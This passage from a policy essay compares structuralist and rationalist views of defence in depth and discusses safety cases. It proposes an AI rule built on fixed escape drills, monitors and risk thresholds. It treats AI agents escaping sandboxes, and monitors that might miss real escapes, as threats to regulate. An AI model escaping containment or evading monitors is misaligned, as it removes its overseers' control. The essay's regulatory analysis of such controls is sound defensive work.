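These arrangements differ partly because safety engineers disagree about when an extra layer of protection is worth having. Nuclear engineers call using several independent layers "defence in depth". In *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (1999), Sorensen and colleagues, who advised the NRC, divided the engineers into two schools.

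Structuralists want every barrier to have another behind it in case it fails, whatever the calculated risk. For instance, they would put a containment building around a reactor even if its designer estimated that the core would melt only once in a million years. Rationalists start with the calculated risk and its uncertainty, and add layers until they are confident enough that the plant meets its safety goal. They might accept a weaker containment for that reactor and demand a stronger one for a reactor they knew less about.

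Both schools accept that estimates are uncertain, but they disagree about whether analysts can quantify enough of that uncertainty. For example, suppose an AI developer's automatic monitor has caught all 1,000 escapes that examiners planted. At 95% confidence, it misses no more than about 0.3% of escapes like those. If agents really escaped 10 times a year, the monitor would miss at most one escape about every 33 years on average. The developer might argue that it no longer needs staff on duty at night.

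A structuralist would keep the staff without doing the sum. A careful rationalist would ask whether real escapes resemble the planted ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they don't, and that in that case the monitor would miss half of them. The expected share of missed escapes is then

(0.9 × 0.003) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0527

That is about one missed escape every two years, so the rationalist would probably keep the night staff too. As long as estimates of AI risk are this uncertain, the two schools will often recommend the same thing. They will disagree more once developers can claim with some justification that their estimates are good.

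Sorensen and colleagues outlined a compromise in which regulators require the main layers of protection on structuralist grounds and use rationalist calculations to decide how strong each needs to be. Part 53 resembles this compromise in drawing on both views. In the copy published by Lexaris, it gives the rationalist reason for defence in depth, which is to "compensate for uncertainties", but also follows the structuralist rule by forbidding exclusive reliance on any single layer.

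### SaferAI's case for using both

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, argue that AI regulation should combine the two methods because every industry they examined does so, though the balance varies. Nuclear power and aviation start from fixed requirements and use probabilities to consider a wider range of risks. Finance relies mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop, while the US Navy relies mainly on fixed requirements for its submarines.

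Between the late 1990s and the 2010s, aviation regulators moved from checking compliance with design rules towards requiring companies to find hazards and manage the risks themselves, because design rules had not prevented accidents caused by a mixture of human, procedural and technical failures. But they kept fixed requirements such as the one for engine failure at take-off.

These industries also had better data, experienced inspectors and technology that engineers understood, so we can't conclude that combining fixed scenarios with risk estimates made them safe. Touzet and colleagues recognise the last difference, which leads to their main proviso. They want firm guarantees against the most severe harms, but developers can't provide them for today's AI models, because nobody can check a model part by part as an engineer checks an aircraft. They therefore call for research into AI systems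 that can be proven safe, and into ways of seeing how existing models reach decisions.

A regulator can demand firm evidence about some safeguards before that research succeeds. For example, an engineer can verify that a switch disconnects the cable between a test network and the internet, because the cable is ordinary equipment. This gives no assurance about the AI model's goals or what it could persuade somebody to do. Even a mathematical proof about a model would depend on assumptions about its surroundings, just as the safety analysis at Fukushima depended on an assumed tsunami height. SaferAI's proviso is therefore a good reason not to treat a passed scenario as a guarantee, but it doesn't justify waiting to require that scenarios be passed.

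### Where a safety case fits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the idea in its nuclear regulation in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that it has met that goal, usually by breaking one large claim into smaller ones. An AI developer might claim that an agent cannot cause a disaster during testing because the sandbox will probably contain it, the monitors would detect an escape, and staff could stop the agent in time.

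Drill results and risk estimates can both serve as evidence for such claims. But Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case does not replace a risk model, because its writers don't usually try to list every path to harm. It is also hard to be confident in a long argument. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure of them all. To be 99% sure of all ten, it would have to be about 99.9% sure of each.

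The company also has an incentive to look for evidence that supports its conclusion. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks people would write better safety cases if they tried to show that the system is unsafe. A fixed scenario helps because the company doesn't choose it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Most of the AI safety cases it reviews focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the finished aircraft didn't crash in tests.

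In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs could continue. This would partly answer the criticism, because the requirement would apply before a model was finished. It could also cover the period in which agents escaped from tests that year, which a safety case for release would miss. Its value would depend on who judged the case and whether they could stop the training. If the developer could approve its own safety case, the case might become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

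Feakins and colleagues also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into rigid standards, because the method is meant to be flexible. A regulator can preserve that flexibility by keeping its few fixed requirements separate from the safety case. The developer could then use its safety case to argue about everything else, but not to excuse a failed drill.

### A combined rule for AI

The following example rule uses invented numbers. One of its fixed scenarios is the earlier escape drill, in which a developer must stop every copy of an agent within 15 minutes.

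The regulator writes a few scenarios and sets their time limits after consulting developers, security specialists and emergency planners. It also sets a risk threshold of a 1 in 1,000 probability per year that a developer's models contribute to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Developers can comment on the scenarios but can't write their own, and the regulator tries out each scenario before enforcing it.

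Each developer models the paths by which its AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The developer gives a range for every step, adds up the risk from the paths it modeled, and states which paths it left out. It must include the fixed scenarios among the modeled paths, so that the drill results affect its estimate. Independent reviewers check the model against the developer's own logs, and the regulator compares the top of the range for the total risk with the threshold. The developer then writes a safety case that explains why the drills, the estimate and its other safeguards are enough, including against the paths it could not model.

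If one path makes up more than a tenth of a developer's total risk estimate and no existing scenario covers it, the regulator has six months to write a new scenario or publish its reasons for not doing so. Estimates can lead the regulator to add a scenario but not to remove one.

Any of three events triggers a revision:

| Trigger | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | An escape involves 2,000 agents, but the drill assumes 1,000 | The regulator raises the number, and every developer reviews its estimate within 30 days |
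| A new capability | A model takes over the reference network in half the assumed time | The regulator shortens the time limits, and the model's developer updates its estimate before testing it further |
| A fixed date | Six months have passed since the last review | The regulator checks every assumption and drops scenarios that others now cover |

The fixed date matters because the other triggers depend on somebody noticing and reporting a change. Six months without a report may mean that nothing has happened, or that the developers' logs are poor.

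#### When the estimate is low but the developer fails the drill

Suppose that a developer estimates a 2% chance per year of a serious escape, a 5% chance that its staff would fail to stop it in time, and a 20% chance that a catastrophe would follow. All three figures are at the top of their ranges. The estimated risk from this path is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002

If the developer's other paths add very little, the total is about a fifth of the threshold. But in the drill, the staff take 40 minutes to stop the agent instead of 15.

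The developer must pause the kind of testing that the drill covers until it passes the drill, but it does not have to withdraw products unrelated to the failure. It must also revise its estimate, because the drill result is evidence about the 5%.

The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the 5% was based on. If the developer gave it as much weight as the results of about 20 earlier drills, one failure raises the figure to about 10% and the total risk to 0.0004, still below the threshold. If the 5% was mostly a guess, with the weight of about two drills, it rises to about 37% and the total risk to 0.0015, above the threshold. A developer that claimed to have a lot of evidence could fail the drill and still meet the threshold, so the time limit has to be a separate requirement.

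The developer might object, perhaps correctly, that the drill was unrealistic. It should be able to appeal and repeat the drill under corrected conditions, but the testing should stay paused in the meantime. Otherwise every company that failed would have a reason to appeal.

#### When the developer passes the drill but the estimate is high

Now suppose the developer stops the agent in 12 minutes, but estimates a risk of 0.004 that criminals will use its model to cause a long blackout. That is four times the threshold, and the drill provides no evidence about this risk. The developer can continue its other work, but it has to reduce the risk or produce better evidence before it offers the model's hacking abilities to more customers. It might check customers' identities or limit those abilities to security companies.

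The regulator should be careful about punishing a high estimate. At the ammonia store, the team with the highest estimate for a truck accident had thought hardest about it. If the regulator restricts only the company that reports a danger, the other companies will learn not to look for it. The regulator should therefore send a description of the blackout path, without the details that would help an attacker, to every developer whose models have similar abilities, and require each of them to estimate it too.
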